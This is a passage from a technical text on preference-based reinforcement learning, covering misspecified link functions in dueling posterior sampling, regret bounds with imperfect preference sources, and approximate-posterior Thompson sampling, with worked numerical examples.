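The learner's own choices would not correct the error either. Suppose it runs two actions at a time and asks which outcome the person prefers. When it runs X against the lottery, it compares X with Y in 29 per cent of cases and X with Z in the rest. When it runs two lotteries and their outcomes differ, it compares Y with Z. People prefer Y to Z 90 per cent of the time, but the logistic fit above predicts 85 per cent. No logistic model matches all three preference rates, so the posterior concentrates on a compromise. However often the learner compares Y with Z, the best-fitting value of X stays between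 about 0.27 and 0.28, and the learner keeps taking the lottery. An even mix of the three comparisons would raise the value of X to 0.294, and the learner would correctly choose X.

A designer who checks the model's fit may at least notice the mismatch. If the other two rates are already known accurately, about 160 comparisons of Y with Z would put the predicted 85 per cent two standard errors from the observed rate. The designer could then try a more flexible link, though it would have more parameters to learn.

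Dueling Posterior Sampling, whose regression assumes a linear link, would estimate X's utility correctly here, but it would make the opposite error if people followed a logistic link. With $\beta = 2$, they prefer Y to X about 80 per cent of the time and X to Z about 65 per cent, and a linear fit estimates X's utility at about 0.33. The learner would then choose X over a lottery worth 0.31.

### Answers that stray from the model

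Instead of naming a particular mistake, an analysis can limit the total size of the mistakes. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, do this for a learner that knows neither the dynamics nor the utility. In each of $N$ episodes, $m$ sources compare its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge, in any pattern, as long as the differences add up to at most $\omega$. Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm has regret of at most

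$$\sqrt{N/m} + \omega,$$

and no algorithm can improve on the larger of the two terms in the worst case. More sources reduce the first term but not the second, because every source may err in the same direction.

Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, because biased answers do the most damage there. They also show that a standard optimistic method that ignores the errors can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt N$. With one source, 10,000 episodes, $\omega = 10$ and all constants set to one, that is 1,000, compared with 110 for their algorithm. Finding the policy with the highest optimistic score, as their algorithm must, is computationally demanding, and for general models they assume a procedure that solves such problems.

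The total $\omega$ describes occasional errors reasonably well, but not a wrong link. In the X, Y, Z example, a logistic judge with the true utilities and $\beta = 1.755$ would come within one percentage point of the real rates for Y against X and for X against Z. The two differences average about 0.0075, so $\omega$ is about 7,500 over a million comparisons split evenly between the two pairs. Comparisons of Y with Z would add more, because the judge is almost five points off for that pair. Since $\omega$ grows in proportion to $N$, the bound allows linear regret.

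Shi and colleagues also measure regret by the probability of beating the reference policy, not by utility. Under a nonlinear link, the policy most likely to win may not have the highest expected utility, so low regret by their measure does not guarantee low regret in utility.

Preferences can also repair a utility that a designer specified badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from that flawed utility and corrects it with comparisons between trajectories. A variant of the method matches, up to constants, the sublinear regret bounds of Pacchiano and colleagues for linear dueling bandits. But it assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it relies on the logistic link being correct instead of the designer's utility.

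### An approximate posterior

Even with a correct model, the learner may be unable to compute its posterior. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) notes that posterior sampling can become intractable in large Markov decision processes, and that it is unclear when the usual approximations work well. Preferences make this harder, because binary answers rarely give a posterior with a simple formula.

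Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that a small but constant error in every round can make regret linear, depending on the kind of error. Let $\Pi$ be the posterior, $Q$ the approximation the learner samples from, and arm 1 the better of two arms.

Suppose first that the posterior has become certain of arm 1, but $Q$ still gives arm 2 a probability of 0.05. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q) = -\ln 0.95$, only about 0.05, yet the learner plays the worse arm in one round out of 20 forever. A limit on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ would prevent this, because that divergence is infinite when $Q$ gives positive probability to something the posterior rules out.

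Now suppose the posterior still gives the worse arm, arm 2, a probability of 0.9 of being the better one, and $Q$ rounds this up to 1. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi) = \ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11. Under $Q$, the learner never plays arm 1. If the rewards of arm 2 carry no information about which arm is better, the posterior stays at 0.9, and the same approximation is just as acceptable in the next round.

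Occasional random choices fix the second problem but not the first. Phan and colleagues have the learner pick an arm at random with probability $p_t$, which tends to zero but has an infinite sum over all rounds. Every arm is then tried infinitely often, so the posterior concentrates, and any finite bound on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ ensures that the approximation does too. Their theorem guarantees sublinear regret but gives no rate. With $p_t = 1/t$, the learner makes only about 14 random choices in a million rounds, which may be far too few to correct a bad start. With $p_t = 1/\sqrt t$, it makes about 2,000, half of them on the worse arm.

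These theorems describe the worst approximation that a given error allows, and Phan and colleagues stress that low regret remains possible. They simulated two arms with means 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favoured the wrong arm, multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 in one case and by 0.3 in another. Both versions had higher regret over 100 rounds than exact sampling, because the first explored too much and the second too little. A posterior that is too wide by a fixed factor still narrows as data arrive, so it need not cause linear regret. The extra width in Dueling Posterior Sampling is of this kind.

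The random-choice remedy covers only bandits. In problems with many steps per episode, such as the combination lock, occasional random actions may never lead the agent to the states where the approximation is wrong.
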